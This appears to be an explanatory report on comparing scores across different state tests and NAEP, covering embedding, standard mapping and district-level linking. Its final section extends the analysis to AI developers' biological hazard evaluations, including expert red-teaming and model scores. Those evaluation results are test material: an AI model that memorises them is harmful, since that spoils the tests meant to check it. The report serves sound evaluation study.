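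States also differed in the help, or accommodations, they allowed. In the late 1990s, 40 states allowed some students extra time, 35 let someone read the questions aloud and 13 permitted word lists or dictionaries. Some of this help makes a score more accurate. A printed mathematics test, for instance, does not measure a blind student's knowledge of mathematics. But too much help can make a score overstate what the student knows, and having a reading test read aloud may change the skill it measures.

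The National Academies committee found too little clear evidence about how accommodations affect scores to adjust for them. Testing more students would not solve this problem, because the same accommodation rules apply throughout a state.

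## Placing shared questions inside different state tests

Policy makers turned to embedding after the first committee's report because it seemed to avoid the main difficulty of linking, which is estimating how students would do on questions they never saw. If every state put some of the same national questions in its test, students would answer those questions themselves. States could keep their own tests and curricula, and students would spend little extra time on testing. But states would still differ in test dates, stakes and accommodations, which can affect how students answer even identical questions.

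Congressional negotiators had described embedding as "effectively, a form of linking". The National Research Council committee on embedding took a broader view, because analysts could calculate a national score from the national questions alone, without statistically linking them to the rest of the state test. The committee therefore asked whether this score would match what the student would have earned on the whole national test, and whether it would mean the same thing in every state.

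### How the committee judged embedding

Daniel Koretz, who had studied Kentucky's test gains, chaired the committee. It met three times in four months and completed its report in nine months. According to the National Research Council, one speaker, John Poggio, explained to the committee why Kansas had abandoned a 1992 plan to embed NAEP questions in its state test.

The committee drew on research into testing conditions but based its case mainly on an analysis of three possible designs. Such an analysis can show that a design allows a certain kind of error, but usually not how large the error would be.

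The National Academies committee compared each design with giving every student two complete tests, one state and one national. If all states gave the national test in the same way, its scores could be comparable, though differences in stakes, curriculum or security could still distort them. The committee noted that parents might be confused if a child did well on one test and badly on the other. It also thought that two good tests of a subject would usually provide more information than one.

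Giving students two complete tests takes extra time and money. Embedding saves time by shortening one of the tests or by counting some questions toward both scores.

### A whole national test that counts twice

In what the committee called the double-duty design, state officials choose the commercial test that best matches their standards and identify which of its questions fit. They write their own questions for any standards the test does not cover. Students take the whole commercial test under the publisher's rules and answer the state's questions separately at about the same time. The national score is based on the whole commercial test, while the state score combines the state's own questions with the commercial ones that fit.

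Suppose the commercial test has 50 questions and the state also wants to base its score on 50. If 30 of the commercial questions fit the state's standards, the state has to write only 20 more. Students then answer 70 questions instead of 100. If only 10 fit, students have to answer 90, and the design saves little.

The committee reported that more than 20 states already used this design. It expected the national scores to be about as good as if students had taken the commercial test alone. But those scores are comparable only among states that use the same commercial test, and the states had not agreed on one. NAEP could not serve as the shared test because no student takes all of it.

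High stakes could also undermine the national score. If some of the commercial questions count toward a state score with serious consequences, teachers have a reason to prepare students for those questions. Hill (1998), in *Critical Design Issues in Assessment*, warned that if a state attached high stakes to a commercial test and reused the same edition every year, its national comparisons would be misleading and would show little about how its students would do on a different test under different conditions.

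### Three NAEP blocks added to a state test

The NAEP-blocks design is closer to what Congress intended. Every state adds the same three blocks of NAEP questions to its test, which takes 45 to 75 minutes per subject. States keep the blocks intact, time them separately and follow NAEP's rules on calculators, accommodations and which students to include. They give the test near the middle of NAEP's testing period and put the blocks first if they are in the same booklet as the state test. Students receive their usual state score and a NAEP achievement level, perhaps with a NAEP score and its margin of error.

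Using the same blocks everywhere makes states easier to compare, but three blocks are only a small part of NAEP. Shortening a test makes its scores less reliable. If the full test has reliability *r* and a fraction *k* of its questions remain, the usual estimate of the shorter test's reliability is

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For example, suppose a 60-question test has a reliability of 0.90 and its scores have a standard deviation of 33 NAEP points:

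| Questions | Reliability | Typical error in one student's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 14 |
| 15 | 0.69 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 25 |

Giving every student the average score would produce a typical error of 33 points, so using five questions is only modestly better than knowing nothing about the student. The formula also assumes that the remaining questions are similar to the ones left out. NAEP's blocks may not meet this condition, because its designers did not intend each block to represent the whole assessment.

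The National Research Council's *Designing a Market Basket for NAEP* (2000) summarizes a workshop on a proposed short form of NAEP. Darrell Bock of the University of Chicago estimated there that a well-made test of 31 questions would have a reliability in the low 0.80s, which is too low for decisions about individuals. He was more concerned about coverage, because NAEP's plan for 4th-grade mathematics had about 60 combinations of topic, type of thinking and question format, and 31 questions could cover only about half of them.

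Scoring is another problem. NAEP's statisticians estimate a range of plausible results for each student from the student's answers and background information, such as race and sex, and then pool these estimates for large groups. The committee pointed out that individual scores would have to rest on the answers alone, so their distribution would differ from that of NAEP's published results.

This could change the percentage of students at each achievement level. Suppose students' true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 33 points, and 6.7 percent of students are truly advanced. Adding random error with a standard deviation of 20 points to each score would make about 10 percent appear advanced. Many more students are just below the cut score than above it, so error moves more students into the category than out of it.

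The committee relied on McLaughlin's study of state tests to estimate roughly how often students would be placed in the wrong level. That study did not embed any NAEP questions, so the error rate for three blocks could be higher or lower. Context effects and higher stakes could also make students perform differently on the blocks than they would on NAEP.

Embedding could also damage NAEP. NAEP reuses secret questions to measure change over time, and if thousands of schools saw them, teachers could start preparing students for them. Suppose an assessment has eight equally long blocks, three become known, and coaching raises the share of correct answers on those three by 8 percentage points. The average across all eight would rise by 3 percentage points, even if students knew no more mathematics than before. States would therefore probably have to use questions that NAEP had already published.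 This would limit the choice of blocks and could make them even less representative, and some students might already have practiced the questions.

### A bank from which each state chooses

The item-bank design gives states the most freedom. A national organization collects questions and tries them out on a national sample to estimate each one's difficulty. Each state then picks as many as it likes, usually to match its curriculum, and places them anywhere in its own test. The difficulty estimates are supposed to put students who answered different questions on the same scale.

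The estimates can correct for a state that picks questions that are easy for everyone, but not for one that picks questions that are easier for its own students than for the rest of the country. Suppose a bank contains equal numbers of algebra and data-analysis questions. State A teaches algebra in 8th grade, and State B teaches data analysis that year. Typical students answer these percentages correctly:

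| | Algebra | Data analysis | Whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| State A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| State B | 40 | 60 | 50 |

The two states are equally able across the whole bank. In a simple scoring model, a student who correctly answers a proportion *p* of questions with difficulty *b* has an estimated ability of

$$\theta=b+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here an ability of 0 is the national average, and every question has a difficulty of 0 because the typical American student answers half of them correctly. If State A chooses only algebra questions, its typical student answers 60 percent correctly and has an estimated ability of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If State B chooses equal numbers of algebra and data-analysis questions, its typical student answers 50 percent correctly and has an estimated ability of 0. If ability has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, State A appears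 to be about 13 NAEP points ahead of State B, even though their students are equally able. If State B chooses only data-analysis questions instead, the two states have the same estimate, but both appear to be about 13 points above the national average.

Teachers can make the distortion worse. If State A's schools spend less time on data analysis and more on algebra, their typical student might answer 70 percent of algebra questions and 30 percent of data-analysis questions correctly. The average for the whole bank would still be 50 percent, but the state's apparent lead over the national average would grow from 13 points to about 28. The committee expected free choice to shift teaching in this way, which would make the national difficulty estimates wrong for the state's students.

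*Three Applications of Customized Testing in Local School Districts* (Forsyth, Ansley and Twing, 1992) provides some direct evidence on how the choice of questions affects results. Teachers in three districts helped customize two commercial tests by removing some questions and adding others. The national percentile ranks for the customized tests could be very different from those for the complete tests.

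Results from TIMSS, the international survey, suggest that the effect on averages can be small. For the 1999 survey, each country selected the questions that suited its curriculum, and researchers recalculated every country's science results on each selection. *The Test-Curriculum Matching Analysis* reports that countries generally did only slightly better on their own selections, and that most changes in their relative performance were not statistically significant.

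The TIMSS analysis is evidence that the choice of questions need not greatly distort national averages. But when students took the survey, their scores did not depend on which questions their country selected, so teachers had no reason to concentrate on those questions. The choice could also affect individual students' scores more than a country's average.

Because states also choose their own test dates, questions from the bank could leak from one state to another. To combine the national questions with the state's own, analysts would need data from a trial the year before or from the current test, and waiting for the current results could delay scores by months. The committee saw the bank as a convenient source of well-tested questions but thought it "very poorly suited" to producing comparable national scores for individual students.

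### The three conclusions

The National Research Council committee reached these conclusions:

1. Embedding part of a national test in state tests will not give individual students valid, reliable and comparable national scores as long as there are substantial differences between the embedded questions and the full national test in content, format or administration. The same is true if the state and national testing programs differ substantially in ways that change how students respond.
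2. A national test designed to give individual scores can provide a common measure if students take all of it under the same standard conditions in every state. States may give their own questions separately and count some of the national questions toward the state score.
3. Embedding takes less of students' time than two full tests, but in practice it is often complex and burdensome and may compromise test security.

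States could remove some of the obstacles in the first conclusion, for example by giving their tests on NAEP's dates. But the committee thought differences in how states used their tests, in students' motivation and in security might be impossible to overcome. It therefore made no recommendations for improving partial embedding and advised against using it for individual scores in most circumstances.

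The committee also noted that embedding is most attractive when state tests differ, because officials then can't compare their results directly. But those differences make a few shared questions a poor guide to performance on the full national test. As tests become more alike, the committee wrote, this obstacle will shrink, but there will also be less need for embedding.

Test makers routinely embed shared questions in different forms or grade levels of the same test to put the results on one scale. This works because those tests already have much in common. Linking is most difficult for states that want a national score but also want to keep a very different test.

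When Achieve began looking for ways to compare state results, one option was a common pool of questions that states could embed in their tests, according to Lawton (1998), in *States Set To Examine How To Make Testing Nationally Comparable*. By early 1999 Achieve had abandoned embedding. Matthew Gandal, its director of standards and assessment, said that states would have had to redesign and reprint their tests, and that four or five questions would not be enough, according to Hoff (1999), in *Achieve Planning New Math Test for 8th Grade*. Embedding also would not have produced results for individual classes.

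Achieve instead proposed a separate 45-minute test that states would give alongside their own. Ten states had signed up by May 1999, according to *Coalition of Governors, Business Leaders Plans for New Math Test* (Viadero, 1999). Achieve chose a common test over shared questions before the committee published its similar conclusion, but the two judgments were not independent because Achieve's staff had briefed the committee at its first meeting.

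Interest in embedding continued. At the 2000 workshop on a short form of NAEP, Joseph O'Reilly, a former president of the National Association of Test Directors, reported that almost all the test directors he had informally surveyed supported a short form if they could build it into state tests, but opposed any extra testing. O'Reilly thought they were imagining 10 to 15 questions that would put the rest of a state's test on the NAEP scale. In 2001 another National Academies committee found that even a form with about 30 questions was unlikely to represent NAEP's content adequately.

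### Comparing how demanding two standards are

The embedding committee thought shared questions might be useful for the less ambitious purpose of finding out whether a state's standards were as demanding as national ones. In 1996 Mark Musick of the Southern Regional Education Board pointed out that 84 percent of 8th graders met the mathematics standard in one state and 13 percent in another. He doubted that students' knowledge differed that much and suspected that one state had set a much lower standard.

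Louisiana used embedding to check its standards against NAEP's. Richard Hill and colleagues placed published blocks of NAEP questions in a trial of questions for the state's new test and used the data to put both sets on one scale. They then compared the scores needed to meet the state's standards with those needed for NAEP's achievement levels. The National Academies committee reported that the state's standards appeared to be at least as difficult as NAEP's.

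This is a weaker claim than that the two tests are equivalent. Two standards can be equally difficult even if they require different skills and different students meet them, as the mismatched classifications in Iowa showed. Louisiana could therefore use the result to judge whether it was asking enough of its students, but not to tell parents whether their child would be "proficient" on NAEP.

The comparison may also be less sensitive to low effort. If students did not try hard in the trial, they probably did worse on both sets of questions, so the relative difficulty of the two might change little. It would be a more serious problem if students had already practiced the published NAEP questions. The researchers would then have overestimated how well those students would do on NAEP, and Louisiana's standards would have looked more demanding than they were.

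## Links built for states and school districts since 1999

Since 2003, federal statisticians have compared nearly every state's standards with NAEP's, as Hill and colleagues did for Louisiana. Researchers at Stanford and Harvard have gone further by placing the average scores of school districts across the country on the NAEP scale. Neither project produces scores for individual students, so both show how far the committees' doubts also apply to groups.

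### Errors that averaging removes

Random errors in students' scores mostly cancel out in a school's or district's average. A district's result could also cover the whole national test if the state embedded different blocks of national questions in different students' tests, as NAEP does with its booklets.

A bias that affects everyone in a group, such as one from a late test date or a different curriculum, does not cancel out. The National Academies committee on embedding thought that such biases made national scores for groups just as doubtful as those for individuals, but it did not estimate how large the biases would usually be.

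An error shared by two districts doesn't distort a comparison between them, and the Stanford method relies on this. For example, a later test date distorts a comparison between states, but not one between two districts in the same state that test on the same day.

### Why 84 percent passed in one state and 13 percent in another

Mark Musick's two states, where 84 and 13 percent of 8th graders met the mathematics standard, show why officials wanted a common scale. If the two standards were equally hard and scores in both states followed a bell curve with the same spread, the average student would be 0.99 standard deviations above the standard in one state and 1.13 below it in the other. A difference that large, about 70 NAEP points or more than four years' progress in reading, is hard to believe.

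The No Child Left Behind Act later required every state to report the percentage of students in grades 3 to 8 who were proficient in reading and mathematics, but let each state choose its own tests and standards. In response, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) estimated where each state's "proficient" cut score would fall on the NAEP scale.

The method is distribution matching, applied to a single cut score. Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, give the example of a state where 70 percent of students meet the state's standard. If the top 70 percent of its students score 241 or higher on NAEP, the standard is equivalent to a NAEP score of 241. In symbols, if *p* is the proportion who meet the standard and *F* is the distribution of the state's NAEP scores, the equivalent score is

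$$y=F^{-1}(1-p)$$

NCES uses both sets of results from the schools that took part in NAEP to calculate a new link for each state, grade, subject and year.

*Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (NCES, 2007) shows a contrast as large as Musick's. In 2005, about 88 percent of 8th graders in Tennessee met their state's mathematics standard, compared with 15 percent in Missouri. Tennessee's standard was equivalent to 230 on NAEP and Missouri's to 311. If scores in each state followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 33 points, the average was about 277 in Missouri and 269 in Tennessee, even though a much smaller share of Missouri's students were rated proficient.

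States with higher percentages of proficient students tended to have lower standards on the NAEP scale, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.91. NCES concluded that differences in the standards could explain most of the variation in the percentages. The correlations show that states differed much less in their NAEP scores than in their pass rates, but they are not evidence that the tests measured the same skills. If every state had the same distribution of NAEP scores, the method would always give the lowest NAEP equivalent to the state with the highest pass rate, whatever its test contained.

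The newest full edition, published in February 2026, uses results from 2022. These are the lowest and highest state standards in the two editions, in NAEP points:

| Grade and subject | 2005 | Gap | 2022 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th-grade reading | 161 (Mississippi) to 234 (Massachusetts) | 73 | 193 (Virginia) to 242 (Massachusetts, Rhode Island) | 49 |
| 4th-grade mathematics | 200 (Tennessee) to 255 (Massachusetts) | 55 | 224 (Virginia) to 257 (Illinois) | 33 |
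| 8th-grade reading | 217 (North Carolina) to 278 (Wyoming) | 61 | 238 (Iowa, Virginia) to 287 (Kansas) | 49 |
| 8th-grade mathematics | 230 (Tennessee) to 311 (Missouri) | 81 | 262 (Iowa) to 315 (Alaska) | 52 |

NCES calculated the 2022 gaps from unrounded scores and left out Puerto Rico. The two editions cover different sets of states, so the comparison is rough. Yee and Cramer also compared 2013 with 2022 for the same states and found that the gap narrowed in every case except 8th-grade mathematics. Even so, the 49-point gap in 4th-grade reading is larger than the 30 points between NAEP's cut scores for "basic" and "proficient".

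Musick's puzzle persists. McGrath (2026), in *Comparing States’ Standards for Proficiency in Math and Reading*, noted in October that some states were reporting 65 or 70 percent of students as proficient and others 30 percent. By then, NCES had published only preliminary results for 2024, which place each state's standard within a NAEP achievement level but give no scores. In 4th-grade reading, 46 of 51 standards fell in NAEP's "basic" range, three fell below it and two reached "proficient".

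### What the mapping can support

NCES uses the mapping to compare how demanding states' standards are. Yee and Cramer warn that the mapping does not evaluate the states' tests or imply that NAEP's achievement levels are more valid than a state's own. It also does not show that the students who pass the state test are the ones who would reach the equivalent score on NAEP. In Iowa, matching had produced about the right percentages but put many individual students in the wrong level.

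NCES checks how consistent schools' results are on the two tests. Analysts apply the mapped cut score to each school's NAEP results and check how closely this reproduces the percentage of its students who met the state standard. If some schools do well on the state test and badly on NAEP, no single cut score will work for every school. The technical notes to the 2022 edition, NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026), express this mismatch as a "relative error". If the mismatch accounts for more than half of the total variation, NCES considers the mapping too inaccurate to be useful without other evidence.

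The 2022 results also allow a direct test of subgroup stability. Ten states gave tests from the Smarter Balanced consortium, whose members share an assessment and a proficiency standard. If the link were perfectly stable, that standard would have the same NAEP equivalent in every state. In 8th-grade mathematics, the equivalent ranged from 289 in California to 299 in Montana.

If each state counts equally, the root-mean-square difference from the ten states' average is about 3 NAEP points, or 0.09 standard deviations. The same measure was about 0.23 standard deviations for the four states that Ercikan studied with 1990 data. Sampling error explains only about a quarter of the variance among the ten states. The rest could come from other causes, such as differences in what schools taught. An error of 3 points matters little when standards are 50 points apart, but it is too large for ranking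 states whose standards are close together.

### How the Stanford method works

The Stanford Education Data Archive estimates each district's average score, not just a single cut score. In *Validation methods for aggregate-level test scale linking*, Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2018) describe the method and test it with data from 2009 to 2013.

Most states do not publish district averages, but they do report how many of each district's students fall into each proficiency category, usually four of them. The researchers estimate the averages from these counts. They assume that, on some version of the state's scale, scores in every district follow a bell curve and all districts share the same cut scores. If a district has average μ and standard deviation σ, the proportion of its students below a cut score *c* is

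$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point.

For example, suppose a state's two cut scores are 0.5 standard deviations below its average and 1 standard deviation above it. If half of a district's students score below the lower cut score, the district's average is at that cut score, or −0.5. If 6.7 percent score above the upper cut score, it is 1.5 of the district's standard deviations above the district's average. That distance, from −0.5 to 1, is also 1.5 state standard deviations, so the district's standard deviation equals the state's. In practice, a statistical model estimates the cut scores and all the districts' averages together.

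The next step places the district on the NAEP scale. If a district's average is *m* standard deviations from the state's average on the state test, its estimated NAEP average is

$$\mu_{\text{NAEP}}+\frac{m}{\sqrt{\rho}}\,\sigma_{\text{NAEP}}$$

Here μ<sub>NAEP</sub> and σ<sub>NAEP</sub> are the state's average and standard deviation on NAEP, and ρ is the reliability of the state test. If the state averages 240 on NAEP with a standard deviation of 35, and its test has a reliability of 0.9, the district in the example would average about 222.

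Dividing by the square root of the reliability corrects for random error in students' scores. This error spreads out the scores on the state test, so a district looks closer to the state average than it really is. NAEP's published standard deviations already allow for such error.

Each state's average on the new scale comes from NAEP itself, and the state test only determines how far each district is above or below it. If a late test date raises every score in a state by the same amount, each district's distance from the state average stays the same, so the result does not change. The method therefore removes much of the error that worried the embedding committee. It cannot remove error that affects some districts more than others, for example if one district's lessons fit the state test unusually well. The method assumes that districts would have the same relative positions if their students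 had taken NAEP instead.

NAEP tested only grades 4 and 8, and only in odd years, so the researchers estimated averages for the other grades and years by assuming scores changed in a straight line between the tested ones. For instance, a state's estimated 6th-grade average is halfway between its 4th- and 8th-grade averages. To check this method across years, they estimated the 2011 results from those of 2009 and 2013, and the errors were no larger than when they used the real 2011 results.

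The archive's developers had no NAEP results for grades other than 4 and 8 to test against. NWEA (2020) compared the archive with its own MAP Growth tests, which thousands of districts use. In the archive, scores rise steadily from grade 3 to grade 8, but on the MAP scale growth levels off by the end of elementary school. The straight line between grades 4 and 8 produces the archive's steady rise, so that rise is not evidence of how fast children learn in each grade.

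### How accurate the district estimates were

About 20 large urban districts, including Atlanta, Chicago and New York City, had enough students in NAEP to receive their own results. Reardon and colleagues did not use these district results to build the link, so they could compare them with the estimates. After allowing for sampling error, they found the following averages across grades and years:

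| Results | Typical error (NAEP points) | Average bias (NAEP points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 4.1 | +1.8 | 0.95 |
| Reading | 3.2 | +1.2 | 0.96 |
| Mathematics | 4.8 | +2.5 | 0.95 |
| White students | 3.9 | +0.7 | 0.98 |
| Black students | 4.1 | +1.8 | 0.96 |
| Hispanic students | 4.1 | +2.1 | 0.94 |

These errors are small compared with the differences between districts. The figures for all students imply that the urban districts' true averages had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The link was fairly stable across the groups in the table, although the researchers found larger errors for Asian students and advised against a separate link for them.

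The errors are still too large for close comparisons. Apart from the shared bias, a typical estimate was off by about 3.6 points. If the errors are independent, the estimated difference between two districts in different states is typically off by about 5 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. That is three times the linking committee's example target for comparing districts. Analysts could be reasonably confident which district was ahead only if the estimates were about 10 points apart or more. Reardon and colleagues warn against ranking districts in different states when the districts' estimates are close.

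The positive bias means the urban districts did better on their state tests than on NAEP, relative to the rest of their states. Because errors within a state must average to zero, other districts' estimates are slightly too low. For example, if a city has a fifth of a state's students and its estimate is 1.8 points too high, the estimates for the rest of the state are about 0.5 points too low on average.

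Reardon and colleagues offer four possible explanations for such errors. The two tests may have excluded different students, or a district's teaching may have matched the state test better than NAEP. Students may have tried harder on the state test, or there may have been score inflation or cheating. Some of the largest errors were in Atlanta in 2009, when there was systematic cheating on the state test. Atlanta's errors were much smaller in 2011 and 2013, after investigators had exposed the cheating. The validation measures the total error but cannot divide it among these causes.

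The researchers also compared their estimates with average MAP scores in roughly 1,000 to 1,800 districts per grade, subject and year. The correlation was 0.93, but it was already 0.87 before the researchers linked the states, when they treated every state's average as equal. Much of the agreement therefore came from differences between districts in the same state, which can be measured without a link to NAEP. Adding the link reduced the unexplained variance from about 24 to 14 percent, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than readers might infer from the 0.93 correlation alone.

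A journal published the study in 2021 with commentaries from other specialists. In *Commentary on Reardon, Kalogrides, and Ho's "Validation Methods"*, Bolt (2021) found preliminary support for using the link in research and asked for more work on the causes of bias in particular districts. In *Commentary on "Validation Methods for Aggregate-Level Test Scale Linking"*, Davison (2021) suspected the bias might depend on how well a district performed, but thought the data could not settle this. The districts with NAEP results were all large and urban, so the most direct check of the link provides little evidence about small or rural districts.

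### What researchers do with the data

Researchers use the archive to look for national patterns. One study found that the average district had no gap between boys and girls in mathematics, while girls were about 0.23 standard deviations ahead in reading and language arts. In *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems*, a chapter of a 2020 National Academy of Education volume, Perie reported that mathematics gaps tended to favor boys more in wealthier districts.

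An error in a district's overall position does not affect the gap between its boys and girls, because both averages shift together. But Linn and Kiplinger found that boys and girls with the same state score could have noticeably different NAEP scores, so a gap estimated from state tests may differ from the gap on NAEP.

Analysts also use district data to follow the recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic. CRPE's *The State of the American Student* (2026) cites an estimate that only 0.5 percent of US students are in districts that have returned to their earlier achievement in both mathematics and reading. The estimate comes from the Education Scorecard, a project of researchers at Harvard and Stanford that has used NAEP to put state results on a common scale.

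The 2018 validation gives less support for measuring change over time than for comparing districts at one time. The urban districts' trends from 2009 to 2013 were too similar for Reardon and colleagues to test whether the link could distinguish them. On average, the districts' estimated mathematics scores rose by 0.43 points a year, while their actual NAEP scores rose by 0.91.

Score inflation distorts these trends if some districts' scores become more inflated than others', but not if it affects a whole state equally, because each new round of NAEP resets the state's average. An estimate of one district's recovery is therefore less certain than a national pattern based on thousands of districts.

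### Whether these links contradict the 1999 conclusions

Specialists still refer to *Uncommon Measures*. Holland returned to the subject in *Assessing the Validity of Test Linking* (2005) to review what had happened since. Perie cites the 1999 work as an important account of the difficulties of linking tests and thinks the central ones remain. Perie says that analysts can link most tests statistically, and that the strict conditions for comparability matter when they interpret the results.

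The later links arguably contradict the committees. The linking committee's first conclusion was against a single scale for the full array of tests, and the committee did not limit it to individual students. The Stanford researchers have since put results from nearly every state's test on one scale, with errors of about 4 points in the districts they could check. The embedding committee expected shared errors to threaten group scores as much as individual ones, but much of that error disappears when analysts anchor each state to its own NAEP results. Reardon and colleagues accept that state tests and NAEP differ in content, motivation and testing conditions. They argue that researchers should measure how much error these differences cause instead of assuming that they make a link infeasible.

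There is a stronger case that the links fall within the limits set in 1999. Three of the committees' main objections were to reporting national scores for individual students, which neither NCES nor the Stanford researchers try to do. The linking committee also accepted that some limited interpretations of linked scores could be defensible. The Stanford researchers propose this kind of limited use, recommending their estimates for studying broad patterns but not for holding schools to account.

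Their scale also requires up to 3,000 separate links, one for each combination of 50 states, six grades, two subjects and five years, whereas Congress had in mind a single link. Each link needs the state's average on NAEP, so the Stanford method depends on an existing national test, while opponents of Clinton's plan had wanted linking to replace a national test.

In the late 1990s, many states lacked a score in at least one of the subjects and grades that Congress cared about most. By 2009, federal law required every state to test reading and mathematics each year in grades 3 to 8 and to take part in NAEP. The success of the later links is therefore weak evidence that the committee misjudged the tests of its time. Its first conclusion was too broad if it ruled out approximate comparisons of groups, but its warnings about individual scores and high stakes still hold.

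A more recent proposal in Florida ran into the same difficulties. Legislators wanted to let high schools replace two state tests with the SAT or ACT and then rate all schools on the state's scale. According to Perie, a study commissioned on the plan found that many students would receive different performance levels depending on which test they took, sometimes four levels apart on a five-level scale. These errors would not have canceled out in the school ratings, because schools with many low-scoring students would have gained from using the SAT or ACT, while schools with high-scoring students would have done better with the state tests. Florida withdrew the legislation.

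## How AI developers' hazard tests differ from one another

AI developers face a version of the problem that Congress gave the two committees. Before releasing a new model (the software behind products such as ChatGPT), leading companies test whether it could help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into protected computer networks. A developer's set of these tests is its hazard suite. Each developer picks its own tests and sets its own thresholds for the results, much as each state picked its own test and decided what "proficient" meant. Anyone who wants to know whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's has to compare results from different suites.

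The committees compared school tests by their content, format, margins of error, conditions and consequences. They did not consider AI, so applying these factors to hazard tests is an inference. Biology is a convenient example because three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all have thresholds for it.

### The thresholds

Developers usually publish a safety framework, which defines thresholds and the precautions they will take when a model reaches one. They also publish test results with each major model, often in a document called a system card.

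OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two thresholds for biology. A model counts as "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and as "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also describes two thresholds. CB-1 relates to existing chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 to novel ones.

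Google DeepMind built its framework around what it calls Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* explained that the company sets these levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and working out the minimum capabilities a model would need. The company updated the framework in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the new version. The framework groups biological hazards with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

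*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, described an emerging consensus that the important question is how much a model helps non-experts. The Forum also considered defining thresholds by the likelihood and severity of harm, but thought this would be hard to do reliably.

AI developers who agree on a general aim can still each decide how to test for "help to non-experts", much as test publishers working from the same mathematics standards could choose what to emphasize.

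### Which skills the tests sample

OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down. Its four tests for the High threshold therefore ask questions about laboratory problems. For the Critical threshold, GPT-6 Astra had to predict the results of mostly unpublished experiments on proteins and viruses. OpenAI treats these tasks as a proxy for the ability to design something dangerous. Some are deliberately remote from any threat, such as one about viruses that infect only bacteria.

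Anthropic used a very different exercise to help judge whether its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description. Teams that included experts used the model on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements, and graders rated their reports on qualities such as feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

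OpenAI's prediction tasks measure numerical accuracy on narrow problems, while Anthropic's exercise depends much more on judgment. A model could score higher than a rival on one and lower on the other, as Ana and Ben did on the two imaginary mathematics tests. Both companies want to know whether a model could help create a novel weapon, but their tests sample different parts of the relevant skills and knowledge.

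Even the order of two models from the same company can depend on the test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor. The successor scored about 3 percentage points higher on a virology test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. Whether a suite of tests showed progress or decline would therefore depend on its mix of virology and molecular biology questions.

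Two of OpenAI's tests show how much tests of one narrow skill can differ. Both require short written answers about laboratory procedures that went wrong, but one uses published procedures with glaring errors and the other uses private procedures with subtler ones. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's score on each test with the 80th-percentile score among a group of scientists. The model scored 41 percent on the published procedures, below the scientists' 80th-percentile score of 54 percent, and 48 percent on the private ones, above their 36 percent.

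Part of this contrast could come from which scientists were tested. OpenAI tested 19 people for the first comparison and 12 for the second. If each group was a random sample of suitable experts, its 80th percentile would typically differ from that of all such experts by about 9 percentile points with 19 people and 11 with 12. The two groups may also have differed in training or experience. Publishers of school tests had the same difficulty with their norm groups, although those were far larger.

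Test suites also change from one model to the next. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the Critical threshold and added three new ones. It was also considering retiring two of its tests for the High threshold because they had become saturated, meaning that models' scores were too high to distinguish one model from another.

Two months later, OpenAI introduced more tests with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) lists tests in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, invents new computational methods, or runs a simulated laboratory. OpenAI described all three as exploratory and had not yet set a threshold for the simulated laboratory.

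Anthropic has changed its tests, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Comparing a company's ratings over time can therefore raise the same problems as comparing a state's results before and after it changed its test and its definition of "proficient".

### Written questions, agent tasks and trials with people

The simplest hazard tests are multiple-choice. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, each with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A model guessing at random would get about 6 percent of four-statement questions right and 0.1 percent of ten-statement questions. On OpenAI's test of practical knowledge, which has four answers per question, it would get 25 percent right. A score of 50 percent therefore means different things on the two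 tests, even if their questions are equally hard.

Other tests have the model work as an agent, using software tools to complete a long task. SecureBio asks models to rebuild biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra reached 83 percent of the published tools' performance across six such tasks, compared with 69 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two models scored almost the same on SecureBio's written questions about human pathogens, at 65.9 and 66.5 percent.

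Some dangers are hard to turn into questions with known answers, so developers ask specialists to probe the model themselves, a method called expert red-teaming. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had two leading experts in pandemic science try to obtain sensitive information with short, open-ended requests, as someone without specialized knowledge might. The experts found the model weak at combining known ideas into new threats. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot check the finding or repeat the exercise on another company's model.

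Anthropic's exercise produced several measures that support different conclusions about Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The model would look like a large advance if Anthropic cared mainly about time saved, but far less dangerous if it cared mainly about whether the plans would work.

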